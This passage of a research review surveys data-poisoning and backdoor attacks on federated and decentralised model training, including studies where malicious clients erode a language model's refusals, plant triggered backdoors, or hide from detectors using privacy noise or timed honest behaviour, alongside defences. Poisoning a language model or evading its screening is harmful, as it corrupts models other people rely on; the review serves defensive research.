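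That number is less alarming than it looks. A squared error of $10^6$ is a distance of 1,000, and $\Delta$ in this example is a million, so one user in a thousand can shift the average by a thousandth of the largest possible contribution. Spread evenly over all the parameters, that shift changes each one by 0.001. An attacker could instead concentrate it in one direction, and a backdoor might not need a large change, but the theorem doesn't establish how a shift of this size would affect the model's behaviour. A developer can also clip long contributions, which limits $\Delta$ directly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would answer that clipping reduces accuracy, which is a fair reply because their claim is about a trade-off.

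The inference from averaging to language models is weaker. Averaging is just one of many learning problems, and a method that fails on the hardest problem can still work on the one a developer cares about.

Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that attackers become easier to spot when a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same point, so honest clients agree more and more as training proceeds, and an attacker who keeps pushing the model away from that point stands out. The researchers proved that training can reach the exact optimum in this case, provided that attackers are few enough.

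The two conclusions differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much honest people agree. Nearly everyone agrees on what a handwritten 7 is, so a large model can fit all their labels. When people complete the same sentence about tennis differently, they will keep pulling the model's probabilities in different directions, however large the model is. A larger model may resolve some of the disagreement by using context, such as an earlier mention of Wimbledon or a favourite player, but not all of it.

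### Does size itself help the attacker?

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, argues that large models are easier to poison even when honest contributors agree. The main theorem covers linear and logistic regression in which the server applies norm clipping or the geometric median to the gradient of every training example. With $H$ honest examples and $P$ poisoned ones, an attacker can make any chosen model a stopping point of the training if the number of parameters $D$ satisfies

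$$D\ge 169\left(\frac{H}{P}\right)^2$$

If about 1% of the examples are poisoned, the threshold is 1.7 million parameters. Collecting more data doesn't raise the threshold unless the poisoned share falls.

Random directions in a large model are almost at right angles, so the gradient from a single honest example points mostly in irrelevant directions. If each example's gradient has length 1 and the model has $D$ parameters, only about $1/\sqrt D$ of that length points towards the correct model, which is a thousandth for a million parameters. A hundred honest examples together contribute about 0.1 in the useful direction, while the irrelevant parts largely cancel out. An attacker can aim a poisoned example entirely in the direction they want, so that one example contributes 1.

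The attack on the geometric median in linear regression is easy to carry out. The attacker draws inputs from the same distribution as everyone else and gives them the labels its target model would predict. If training reaches that target, the poisoned examples fit perfectly and their gradients are zero. The combined pull of the honest examples is then too weak to move the geometric median away from zero, so training stops. The inputs don't reveal the attacker, and a person with different opinions might supply the same labels.

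The theorem proves that training would stay at the target if it got there, but not that it would get there. It also assumes that honest inputs are spread evenly in all directions, which real text is not, and that the attacker chooses the inputs as well as the labels. Because of its constants, the main version needs about 150 billion honest examples at 1.7 million parameters, though Hoang describes a variant for smaller datasets.

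The experiments suggest that the problem also occurs outside those conditions. Two malicious gradients seriously damaged a linear regression with 5,000 honest examples, even with the trimmed mean as a defence. On small pictures of digits and clothes, adding parameters first improved a simple classifier and then made it much worse, although no more than 1% of the inputs were malicious. However, the attackers in these tests sent gradients directly, and an attacker who can only supply data may be unable to produce the same gradients in a neural network.

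Hoang leaves neural networks as an open problem but suggests, based on an informal version of the argument, that models trained in highly adversarial settings should not exceed billions of parameters. Frontier language models are far larger and work well, so the theorem is a poor guide to how large a model a developer can safely train today. Their success doesn't refute the argument, because it concerns an attacker who directs a fixed share of the data towards one target, while the false and hateful text already on the web pushes models in many directions at once.

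### What the limits leave out

All the lower bounds are worst-case results, proving that some arrangement of honest and malicious clients defeats every method. A particular system may be much easier to defend. Allouah and colleagues ran a regression task with three attackers and seven honest clients. Each honest client held one example, which is about as heterogeneous as data can be. Robust training still succeeded, which earlier theory could not explain.

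The limits also assume that the server knows nothing about the clients beyond what they report. If the ten clients that reported 1 are hospitals under contract, they are probably honest. If they are accounts all opened on the same afternoon, they probably aren't. Either fact breaks the tie without changing the aggregation rule, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend certifying the people who provide data. They are less hopeful about open platforms, noting that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. Honest clients may not even be a majority on such platforms.

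Finally, the size of an error in an average doesn't show how dangerous the resulting behaviour is. An error of 0.055 might only make a keyboard suggest a slightly less popular word. But a small error doesn't rule out a backdoor, for the same reason that a convergence theorem doesn't. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the honest average is itself a doubtful target, since real people also write abuse and misinformation.

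Looking at the data would help with some contributions but not others. If a client labels a photograph of a Southwest Airlines plane as a truck, anyone who could see the photograph would know the label is wrong. The server cannot tell this malicious contribution from an unusual one only because federated learning hides the photograph. But if two people disagree about whether a comment is abusive, a developer can read the comment and both answers and still not know whether either person is acting in bad faith. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that an attacker in content moderation can always claim that its data are honest, and that a developer who discards them as outliers may be discarding the views of a minority.

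## Can contributions stay private and still be checked?

Robust rules such as Krum and the median have to compare individual updates, but those updates leak private data. Secure aggregation hides them by showing the server only their sum, so the server can't compare updates or clip the ones that are too long. It can ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client will ignore the request.

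In principle, the clients could run Krum jointly on encrypted updates, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, rule this out because it would take too many resources to be practical. A limit on the length of updates is easier to enforce because each client can measure its own update and prove that the length is within the limit. To work out its Krum score, a client would need to see everyone else's update.

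### Proving that an update is short enough

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify a statement about a hidden number without learning anything else about the number. RoFL adds such proofs to secure aggregation.

1. The client converts its update to whole numbers and commits to each one. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides the number, and the client can't change the number afterwards.
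2. The client proves that every committed number lies within a permitted range.
3. To limit the update's length, the client also commits to the square of each number, then proves that the squares are correct and that their total is below the limit.
4. The server checks the proofs and drops any client whose proof fails.
5. The server multiplies the remaining commitments together. For two numbers $a$ and $b$ with masks $r$ and $s$, this gives

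$$g^{a}h^{r}\cdot g^{b}h^{s}=g^{a+b}h^{r+s}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public constants. The product is a commitment to the sum, so the server can remove the total of the masks and recover the sum of the updates.

The range check is necessary even if only the total length matters, because the arithmetic wraps around. In the earlier example with Ann, Ben and Cleo, it wrapped at 100. Suppose the squares may add up to at most 25. A client that submits 10 has a square of 100, which wraps to 0 and passes. Requiring every number to be at most 5 closes this gap. (Real systems wrap at a number with more than 70 digits, which a sum of permitted squares can't reach.)

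Earlier, Cleo sent 50 when an honest client would have sent 2. With a limit of 10, she couldn't produce a valid proof for 50, but she could still send 10 and raise the total from 15 to 23.

An attacker could also use masks that don't cancel. RoFL detects this but can't identify the client responsible, so the server abandons the round and tries again with other clients. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker can stop training altogether if the server can detect bad inputs but not remove them.

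In EIFFeL, the clients check one another's updates. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares and sends them to the other clients, and a small group of clients can't reconstruct the update from their shares. There are more shares than the check requires, so the server can correct false results from malicious clients. The check can use any public formula that applies to a single update, not only a limit on its length. With 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as a system without attackers, at 2.4 seconds per round. But the amount of data each client sends grows with the square of the number of clients.

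Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, reduced this cost by having the client commit to its whole update in 256 bits, where RoFL needs a separate commitment for each parameter. They compared the systems for 1,000 clients, up to 5% of them malicious, and a model with about 262,000 parameters:

| System | Upload per client | Can the server finish the round if clients cheat? |
|---|---|---|
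| Secure aggregation without checks | 1.03 MB | No |
| RoFL | Over 51 MB | No |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | Yes |
| ACORN, detection only | 1.03 MB | No |
| ACORN, with removal of cheats | 1.35 MB | Yes |

The proofs now add almost nothing to the upload, but they still take a lot of computing. With the detection-only version of ACORN, a laptop needed 296 seconds for an update with about a million parameters, and a phone took roughly three times as long. At that rate, a phone would need more than two hours per round for a model with 10 million parameters, the largest size Daly and colleagues have trained in Google's new system.

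Lycklama and colleagues check only a random sample of parameters, which the server picks after the client has committed to its update. If 0.5% of the parameters in a malicious update break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 will miss them all only once in 100 million attempts. For 262,000 parameters, sampling cut the client's work from 154 seconds to 9. But an attacker who puts the whole change into a single parameter would escape about 99% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues think this attack would have to be extraordinarily sophisticated. Bell and colleagues reject a similar shortcut in another system because changing one or a few parameters by a large amount can corrupt a model. Their objection seems right for any system that relies on the limit as a guarantee.

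The version of ACORN that removes cheats also needs nine to 13 exchanges of messages within each training round for 1,000 clients, and phones often drop out while they wait. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to three, but the client does about 1.6 times as much computing. A malicious client can then affect the sum only by choosing a false update within the permitted range.

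### What an attacker can do within the limit

Sun and colleagues gave no method for choosing the clipping bound. Lycklama and colleagues have each client report the length of its update, and set the bound at 1.5 times the median. A minority of dishonest clients can't move the median far, so the server doesn't need to verify the reports. The bound also tightens as honest updates shrink towards the end of training. The clients give up a little privacy, since the server learns each update's length.

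With this limit in place, they repeated the attacks that earlier researchers had disagreed about. One attacker took part in every round, alongside 29 honest clients in the handwriting tests and 39 in the photograph tests. Attempts to relabel ordinary 7s or green cars succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training. The attack on European-style 7s, which honest clients rarely have, succeeded 50% of the time after 75 rounds, and the attack on Southwest Airlines planes reached the same rate after 500. When the researchers made the ordinary pictures rare by adding a pixel pattern, success rose by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and 25 on the photographs.

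This fairly controlled comparison supports the explanation that the choice of trigger determines whether clipping works. Attackers who only mislabelled their data and ran the normal training software also planted the rare backdoors, though less effectively. Their proofs of length would be genuine, because such a proof covers only the size of an update, not the data behind it.

### Running published code on hidden data

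With trusted hardware, the server proves which program will process the clients' data, and the clients don't have to prove anything about their updates. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues at Google proposed this design in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), partly because cryptographic aggregation is hard to scale and vulnerable to fake clients. Daly and colleagues describe the production system.

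1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the full text of the training program and digital fingerprints of the software that will run it.
2. The phone checks that the log lists both the policy and the software that manages the keys. It then encrypts its data and ties them to the policy.
3. A sealed server starts the program, and its processor issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. This step is called attestation.
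4. The key manager releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches the policy.
5. The program trains the model and releases noisy results. Outsiders can read the code to check how it adds the noise.

The program can read every contribution, so it could run Krum, take a median or search for suspicious repeated text without showing anything to Google's staff. Daly and colleagues report workloads for private training but none for screening out poison. A screening program would also be awkward to maintain, because the policy fixes the program before the phones upload their data. If engineers learn of a new attack afterwards, they can change settings the program was written to load, but they can't run a new program on data already uploaded. They also can't open the examples a filter rejected to check whether it was right.

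Attestation confirms which code is running but doesn't check whether the data is true. If thousands of phones upload a false sentence about pasta from Astoria, the published program will run as specified and train on it.

According to Daly and colleagues, Intel's OpenFL also puts trusted hardware on the clients, and the server accepts an update only after checking which code produced it. This check would stop an attacker from scaling up an update, but not from mislabelling a training photograph.

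Google has extended its system in stages. In March 2025, InfoQ reported that Gboard was using it to discover new words in more than 900 languages. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* explains this application. Later that year, Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* described a language model that runs inside the sealed servers and answers questions about private conversations, such as whether the user is frustrated. Only noisy totals leave the servers. By September 2026, Google was also using the system to train Gboard's models. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly et al., 2024) suggests that the design could extend to large language models, though much larger models may need graphics processors inside the sealed servers and faster communication between them.

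The hardware doesn't hide everything. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) found ways for an insider to get around their own Google platform's privacy guarantees. In one attack, the insider fills a server with fake contributions from Android users of several apps, plus one real contribution from the target. The server's encrypted message to the next machine is 190 bytes long if the target also uses one of those apps on Android, but 217 bytes if the target uses Reddit on an iPhone, because the message then needs an extra entry. The insider can't decrypt the message but can measure its length. Random padding now disguises the length, and the researchers propose a similar defence for memory use. They leave other leaks open, including the timing of messages and the pattern of memory access.

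Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to find more flaws in trusted hardware, so in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* they combine it with secure aggregation. Even the sealed server never decrypts an individual contribution, so a flaw in the hardware exposes less. But this brings back the conflict between privacy and checking, because a program that receives only the sum can't run Krum or look for suspicious contributions. Google is applying this design to statistics about Android's safety features, where being unable to check individual contributions matters less than it would in training a model.

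### Limiting one contributor's influence

Differential privacy limits what any contributor can do to the result, whether or not that contributor is honest. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one contributor's data, and let $S$ be any set of possible results. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

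$\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, which the next calculation leaves out. Suppose that $D$ includes an attacker's data, $D'$ replaces that data with honest data, and $S$ contains every model that classifies Southwest planes as trucks. If honest training produces such a model 1% of the time and $\varepsilon=1$, one attacker can raise the probability to at most about 2.7%.

The effect of two attackers can be bounded by considering the changes to their data one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so both together multiply it by at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$. By the same reasoning, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one contributor becomes a guarantee of $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ contributors who work together.

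| Attackers working together | Guarantee for the group | Highest possible probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\varepsilon = 1$ | 2.7% |
| 2 | $\varepsilon = 2$ | 7.4% |
| 3 | $\varepsilon = 3$ | 20% |
| 4 | $\varepsilon = 4$ | 55% |
| 5 | $\varepsilon = 5$ | 100% (no protection) |

If 0.01% of ten million phones are malicious, there are 1,000 attackers, and $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.005 for the guarantee to rule anything out. Google's budgets are far larger. Daly and colleagues' best English model has a budget of 0.215 in a different unit, which a standard conversion turns into an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.7 with $\delta$ at one in a million. At that $\varepsilon$, the guarantee would allow even a single phone to raise the probability from 1% to about 39%.

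It also matters whether the guarantee protects single examples or whole clients. If it protects single examples, one client with 100 poisoned examples counts as a group of 100.

These are upper limits, and real attacks often achieve much less. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) tested a backdoor on handwriting from 2,400 clients, with 24 clients per round, one of them an attacker. The backdoor worked 88% of the time without a defence and 37% with clipping alone. That fell to 6% when the server clipped the updates and added enough noise for $\varepsilon=3$, and to 10% when each client instead added noise during its own training. The model lost only a little accuracy. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) also found that private training resists a few poisoned examples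 but becomes vulnerable when there are enough of them.

Noise that clients add themselves protects the model only if attackers add it too. Naseri and colleagues found that when only honest clients added noise, a backdoor could be more successful than in an undefended system.

The limit also applies to honest clients, so one with unusual photographs can't teach the model much about them either. More generally, Lycklama and colleagues argue that a model has to memorise rare cases to handle them well, and that the same ability lets an attacker plant a rare backdoor.

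### When privacy noise hides an attacker

Noise added to protect privacy makes honest updates look less alike, so a malicious one is harder to notice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that backdoor attackers can use this noise to get past detectors that would otherwise catch them.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, worked out how serious this is for robust aggregation when clients don't trust the server and add noise to their own gradients. If a client computes its gradient from $b$ examples, and no example's gradient is longer than $C$, the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter is

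$$s=\frac{2C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\varepsilon}$$

With $C=1$, $b=100$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, $s$ is about 0.21. For a model with $d$ parameters, the length of the whole noise vector is about $s\sqrt d$. With a million parameters, that is about 212, while the gradient's length is at most 1. Krum's guarantee does not apply here because it requires a gradient several times longer than the typical error in it.

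The client would need about 21,000 examples per gradient just to reduce the noise to a length of 1, and ten times as many for a model 100 times as large. If the number of examples doesn't grow with the model, the share of attackers the rule can tolerate has to shrink. Guerraoui and colleagues concluded that combining the standard methods is impractical for large models.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, object that this analysis relies on a condition that is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Training may still succeed when the condition fails. They instead proved a lower limit on the error of any method that tolerates $f$ malicious clients out of $n$ and keeps each client's data private from the server. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at least

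$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2nm^2}+\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m^2}+\frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

Here each client has $m$ examples, and $G$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. The term with $d$ is the error that privacy alone adds, the term with $G^2$ is the error that robustness alone adds, and the middle term is the extra error from requiring both. Doubling every client's data divides the $d$ term and the middle term by four but doesn't reduce the $G^2$ term.

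The middle term is $f/d$ times the error from privacy alone. With ten attackers and a million parameters, that is a hundred-thousandth, so a large model that can tolerate the privacy noise can also tolerate the error this term adds for robustness. Allouah and colleagues designed a method that nearly reaches the lower limit for problems with a bowl-shaped error. It averages the $n-f$ updates that vary least in any direction, but finding them means checking every possible group, the same impractical search that Krum avoids. The known error bounds for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians have an additional factor of $d$ in the middle term. The lower limit applies only when privacy is very strict. With 100 clients and 1,000 examples each, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.007.

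Privacy and robustness conflict here because clients have to hide their data from the server. Allouah and colleagues cite other work showing that the two help each other when the server is trustworthy and only the finished model has to protect people's data. A program in sealed hardware could act as that server, comparing the original updates and then adding noise only to the result. For a plain average of 10,000 clipped updates, this noise can be 100 times smaller than the noise that remains in the average when every client adds its own. Krum would lose this advantage because changing one person's data can make it select a completely different update, and the noise would have to be large enough to hide the whole difference between the two updates.

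## Do the findings hold for language models trained by many parties?

Most of the classic experiments used small image classifiers and word predictors. A modern language model has billions of parameters, and its developer wants it to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime. Researchers have now tested attacks on models of this kind trained by many parties, and the older aggregation rules have mostly failed to stop the attacks.

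Clients rarely train all of a language model's parameters. They usually freeze the original model and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. In the most common kind, called LoRA, each frozen matrix $W_0$ that gets an adapter is replaced by

$$W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices of rank $r$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $r=8$, the client trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The server then combines the clients' adapters by the same rules as before.

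### Clients that teach a model to comply

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) had ten clients jointly fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each client had 500 examples of requests and answers, and the server sampled three clients in each of 100 rounds. Seven clients trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, while three malicious clients trained on harmful requests with compliant answers. The malicious clients could take these examples from a public safety dataset or have another language model write them. They ran the normal training procedure, so the attack was data poisoning.

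The researchers then gave the finished model harmful requests. They measured how often its answers contained a refusal phrase and how often a second model classified the answers as safe. The table shows the results when the harmful examples came from the public dataset.

| Training method | Answers with a refusal phrase | Answers judged safe | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attackers | 83% | 66% | 4.2 |
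| Averaging | 50% | 26% | 4.1 |
| Median | 49% | 24% | 3.9 |
| Krum | 55% | 28% | 4.2 |
| Averaging, then safety training by the server | 77% | 84% | 4.2 |

The attack made the model much less safe but hardly less helpful. (The abstract's figure of a 70% reduction seems to be a relative one, since the largest drop in the results is 55 percentage points.)

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of Krum and the median to the similarity between honest and malicious training. Honest clients train the model to answer ordinary questions in detail, and malicious clients train it to answer harmful questions in detail, so their updates change the model in similar ways. An attacker who relabels 7s as 1s, by contrast, contradicts honest clients who have 7s. When the researchers compared the directions of all the updates, the malicious ones didn't form a visible group.

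In a version of the experiment with different honest data, one malicious client in ten cut the refusal rate from 79% to 55%. Two cut it to 36%, three to 39% and four to 34%. The Krum defence raised the rate from 36% to 53% with two malicious clients but lowered it from 55% to 48% with one. These irregular results suggest that differences of several points between defences may be due to chance.

The last row of the table shows the defence that Ye and colleagues propose. The server has a language model write harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, then trains the combined model on 1,000 of these examples. It doesn't try to identify the malicious clients. The resulting model gave more answers that were judged safe than the model trained without attackers, because the honest clients' data had taught refusal only imperfectly.

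This works because the developer knows how the model should respond to harmful requests and can write examples. The attack also has no trigger, so an ordinary safety test would reveal it. A backdoor is harder to deal with. *Ghost in the Cloud*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that a single participant could plant one that weakened the safety training of a jointly trained model. The backdoor attack succeeded 80% of the time, and server checks for poor performance and harmful answers had a detection rate of only 7%.

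### What each defence has to see

Three defences look for the poison in different places. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines each client's adapter update. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the updates with one another. In *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the clients search their own data before training starts. The table gives one typical result for each.

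| Defence | What it examines | Attack in the test | Without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Each adapter update | 3 of 10 clients teach compliance with harmful requests | 52% of answers refuse | 84% refuse |
| Chen and colleagues | Similarity between updates | 4 of 10 clients plant a backdoor | Backdoor works 71% of the time | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | The clients' own examples | 10% of the data at each of 25 honest clients is poisoned | Backdoor works 98% of the time | 0% |

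Tao and colleagues train a simple classifier, called a probe, before the joint training begins. They simulate honest and malicious clients, record how each changes the adapter's $B$ matrices in the model's first layer, and scale this list of changes to length 1. If $x$ is the scaled list, the probability that the client is malicious is

$$s=\sigma(a^\top x+c)$$

where the weights $a$ and the constant $c$ come from the labelled simulations, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The server gives suspicious clients less weight in the average.

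The probe succeeds even though malicious updates don't form a visible group, because it has learned from examples which parameters matter. Krum and similar rules instead add up the differences over all parameters equally. The probe was trained on different examples from the same two collections of harmful answers that the simulated attackers used, so the tests don't show whether it would recognise a new kind of attack. It also transfers poorly from one base model to another, and it requires every client to start from the same random adapter.

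The version in the table scores the update a client actually contributes. Its scores become less reliable as the model changes, so the server stops revising them after 20 of the 100 rounds. An attacker who behaved honestly for those 20 rounds would keep its weight for the other 80. In one of four tests on a second base model, Qwen2.5, this version raised refusals only from 61% to 69%, while Multi-Krum reached 73%.

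Tao and colleagues' best version raised refusals to 98% in that test and remained effective when half the clients were malicious. In this version, each client trains a second "shadow" adapter, which the server inspects but never adds to the model. A client that controls its own software could cheat by training the shadow adapter on honest data and the real one on harmful data, so the high scores apply only to attackers who use the training software as instructed.

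Chen and colleagues build on the observation that attackers with a common goal send unusually similar updates. The server links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, which means they point in nearly the same direction. It then describes each client by its position in the resulting network and removes those that don't fit the majority pattern. In one example, the four attackers were all linked to one another and the six honest clients had no links.

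On one task, this method caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly removed 2.3% of honest ones. But it needs several attackers to compare. With a single attacker among ten clients, it caught only 30% to 40% of malicious updates. Even without a defence, though, a lone attacker's backdoor worked only about 10% of the time on average. With three attackers and a trigger that mentions the current year, the method caught 17% of malicious updates, and the backdoor worked 34% of the time, about as often as with no defence. According to the abstract, the method consistently keeps attack success below 10%, but the main results include rates of 18% and 21%.

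Four honest hospitals with similar patients might also send very similar updates, and the server could remove them for the same reason. The attackers in these tests all taught the same behaviour, so attackers who deliberately varied their data might be harder to group.

### Honest clients with poisoned data

Krum and the median both try to separate good clients from bad ones. Zhao and colleagues consider a case in which every client is honest but has collected some poisoned text from its users. Picking a good client doesn't solve this, because every client's update contains some of the poison. Each defence left the backdoor working more than 90% of the time in 12 of 16 tests.

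In ProtegoFed, the clients and the server filter the data together.

1. For each of its examples, a client computes how training on that example would change a small part of the adapter. It converts these changes into frequencies, much as audio software separates low notes from high ones, and groups similar examples.
2. The client sends the server the average of its largest group, but none of its text.
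3. The server groups the clients' averages, which excludes clients whose data are mostly poisoned, and sends back the average of the largest group.
4. Each client repeats its grouping with this reference point included and trains only on the examples that fall in the same group as the reference.

The method relies on the fact that backdoors commonly connect many questions with a single response, while ordinary training connects many questions with many different answers. The model learns the simpler backdoor pattern faster, and the difference shows up in the low frequencies. In the main tests, the method found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor then never worked. Filtering took about 13 seconds in total and lowered accuracy on clean data by less than one percentage point.

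But every poisoned answer in those tests ended with the same sentence telling the reader to click a link, so a simple search for repeated sentences might have found many of them. When Zhao and colleagues used four different responses to one trigger, the method found only 62% of the poisoned examples. They point out that this backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence. This is somewhat reassuring, but four responses to one trigger is a narrow test of what an attacker might try.

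The method also assumes that enough clients hold mostly clean data to give the server a good reference point. Clients that are themselves malicious can ignore the filter. When 40% of clients were malicious, the backdoor worked 40% of the time with ProtegoFed alone and never when the server also screened the updates.

Of the three defences, only ProtegoFed leaves individual adapter updates hidden. Its server receives one average from each client before training and could then use ordinary secure aggregation. The other two must read every client's update, either directly or through a program in sealed hardware.

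Zhao and colleagues also tested nine models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Without a defence, the backdoor worked between 78% and 99% of the time, and the larger models were no more resistant. This is evidence that the problem isn't confined to small networks, although the largest models have far more than 70 billion parameters.

### Joint training without a server

Organisations that don't want to rely on a central server can use decentralised fine-tuning, in which each participant sends its adapter to a few neighbours and averages the ones it receives. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tested a network of 16 participants with one attacker, whose backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests containing a trigger word. An honest participant that averages in the attacker's adapter absorbs part of the backdoor and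 passes it on in the next round.

For the first twelve rounds, the honest participants' models behaved almost normally. The backdoor then spread quickly, and by the end it worked 78% of the time in the worst-affected of these models. A participant that checked its model early could easily have missed the backdoor.

The researchers' defence tests how an adapter behaves. Each recipient gives the adapter a few example conversations, one of which contains a refusal, and measures how readily it copies the refusal. A backdoored adapter copies it more often than a clean one, even when the recipient uses the wrong trigger word. A second test looks for refusal sentences the adapter has memorised. The recipients share their results and decide the first test by majority vote.

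The two tests missed 10% and 8% of the attacker's adapters when used separately, and none when used together. Average backdoor success among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. The defence by Biswas and colleagues requires a majority of each participant's neighbours to be honest. It looks specifically for refusals, so defenders must know what kind of behaviour the attacker wants, though they don't need to know the trigger.

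### Open networks and their checks

Other projects let strangers contribute computing power over the internet. These contributors don't need private data, so the main concern is whether their computers did the work correctly.

- **Prime Intellect** trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 2025. Outside computers generated answers for reinforcement learning, and a method called TOPLOC checked that the approved model had really produced them. The network also assigned the questions.
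- **Templar** pays contributors to train a shared model. Its validators test whether a contributor's update lowers the model's error on sample text.
- **Nous Research** has randomly chosen computers in its Psyche network act as witnesses, which confirm that other computers' results arrived.
- **Gensyn** designed a system called Verde, in which several computers run the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step on which they disagree and recomputes it.

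None of these checks establishes that a contribution is harmless. An update can lower the error on ordinary text and still contain a backdoor, for the same reason that accuracy tests miss backdoors. A witness can confirm that a result arrived, but this doesn't show what the result does to the model. Recomputation detects a computer that departs from the agreed program, but if the agreed training data are poisoned, every computer that follows the program will get the same poisoned result.

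*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies poisoning in decentralised reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The participants exchange their answers as text, and each updates its own copy of the model.

The method they attacked, GRPO, compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for the same question:

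$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two of four answers are right and score 1, while the other two score 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. That value applies to every word in the answer, so if an attacker adds an irrelevant phrase to a correct solution, training reinforces the phrase as strongly as the arithmetic.

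In the main tests, one of four participants was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. After about 40 rounds, one attack had inserted the phrase "All hail to the thief" into nearly all of the answers that the honest participants' models gave to maths problems. Another attack made these models treat 2 + 2 as 5 in about 90% of relevant cases. A third made more than half of the programs they wrote load a software library that an attacker might control.

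The researchers propose two defences. A participant can check whether the shared model would plausibly have written an answer, or it can ask another language model to judge the answer. The first works best if all participants have the same model, which is true only in some networks. The defences stopped every attack except one that made answers unnecessarily long. For that attack, the malicious participant asked the model the same question 80 times and submitted the longest of the highest-scoring answers.

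This exception exposes a gap in any check on where an answer came from. The approved model did write the long answer, so a check like Prime Intellect's would have no obvious reason to reject it. The attacker influenced training only by choosing which answers to submit. Assigning the questions prevents some attacks, since the false equation spread only when attackers could pick questions that involved it. Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting answer length, but that wouldn't stop someone from selecting answers for another quality, such as tone.

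An attacker may not need to see any text. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* describes a model with 1 billion parameters whose layers were divided among four computers. An attacker who controlled one of the middle computers planted a backdoor that produced unsafe answers to 94% of prompts containing the trigger, while the model still performed normally on its intended task. The backdoor still worked about 60% of the time after further safety training, so this kind of repair was much less effective here than it was for Ye and colleagues. The attacker did need a copy of the original model, which participants in an open network would normally have.

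### How a frontier laboratory differs

Attacks that require control of a participant's computer carry over poorly to frontier laboratories, which usually train their models on machines that they own or rent and that run their own software. That software determines how each machine computes its updates, and no outsider controls any of the model's layers. Someone who broke into the data centre could change this, but that would be an ordinary security problem, which the laboratory could look for by inspecting its own machines.

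Attacks that use only data carry over better, because much of a laboratory's text and many of its ratings come from outside. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the malicious clients only trained on bad examples, and a laboratory that mixed the same examples into its own data would probably weaken its model's refusals too. Zhao and colleagues studied the closest match, in which everyone who trains the model is honest and the poisoned data comes from users. The attackers' shares in these experiments were large, though. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in most tests and found that a backdoor began to appear at around 2%, while Ye and colleagues usually made 30% of the clients malicious.

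A laboratory can also pool its data, which makes poison easier to find. Zhao and colleagues ran an existing filter designed for pooled data separately at each of ten clients. In one test, it found only 49% of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor still worked 86% of the time. Each client had too few examples for the filter to reliably tell poisoned examples from clean ones. A laboratory with pooled data wouldn't have that difficulty, and it could inspect any example the filter flagged.

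## What changes when the signal is human feedback?

A laboratory that inspects a flagged rating can see the prompt, the two answers and which one the rater preferred, but it may not know why the rater preferred it.

### From ratings to behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a reward model to predict which answers raters will prefer, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

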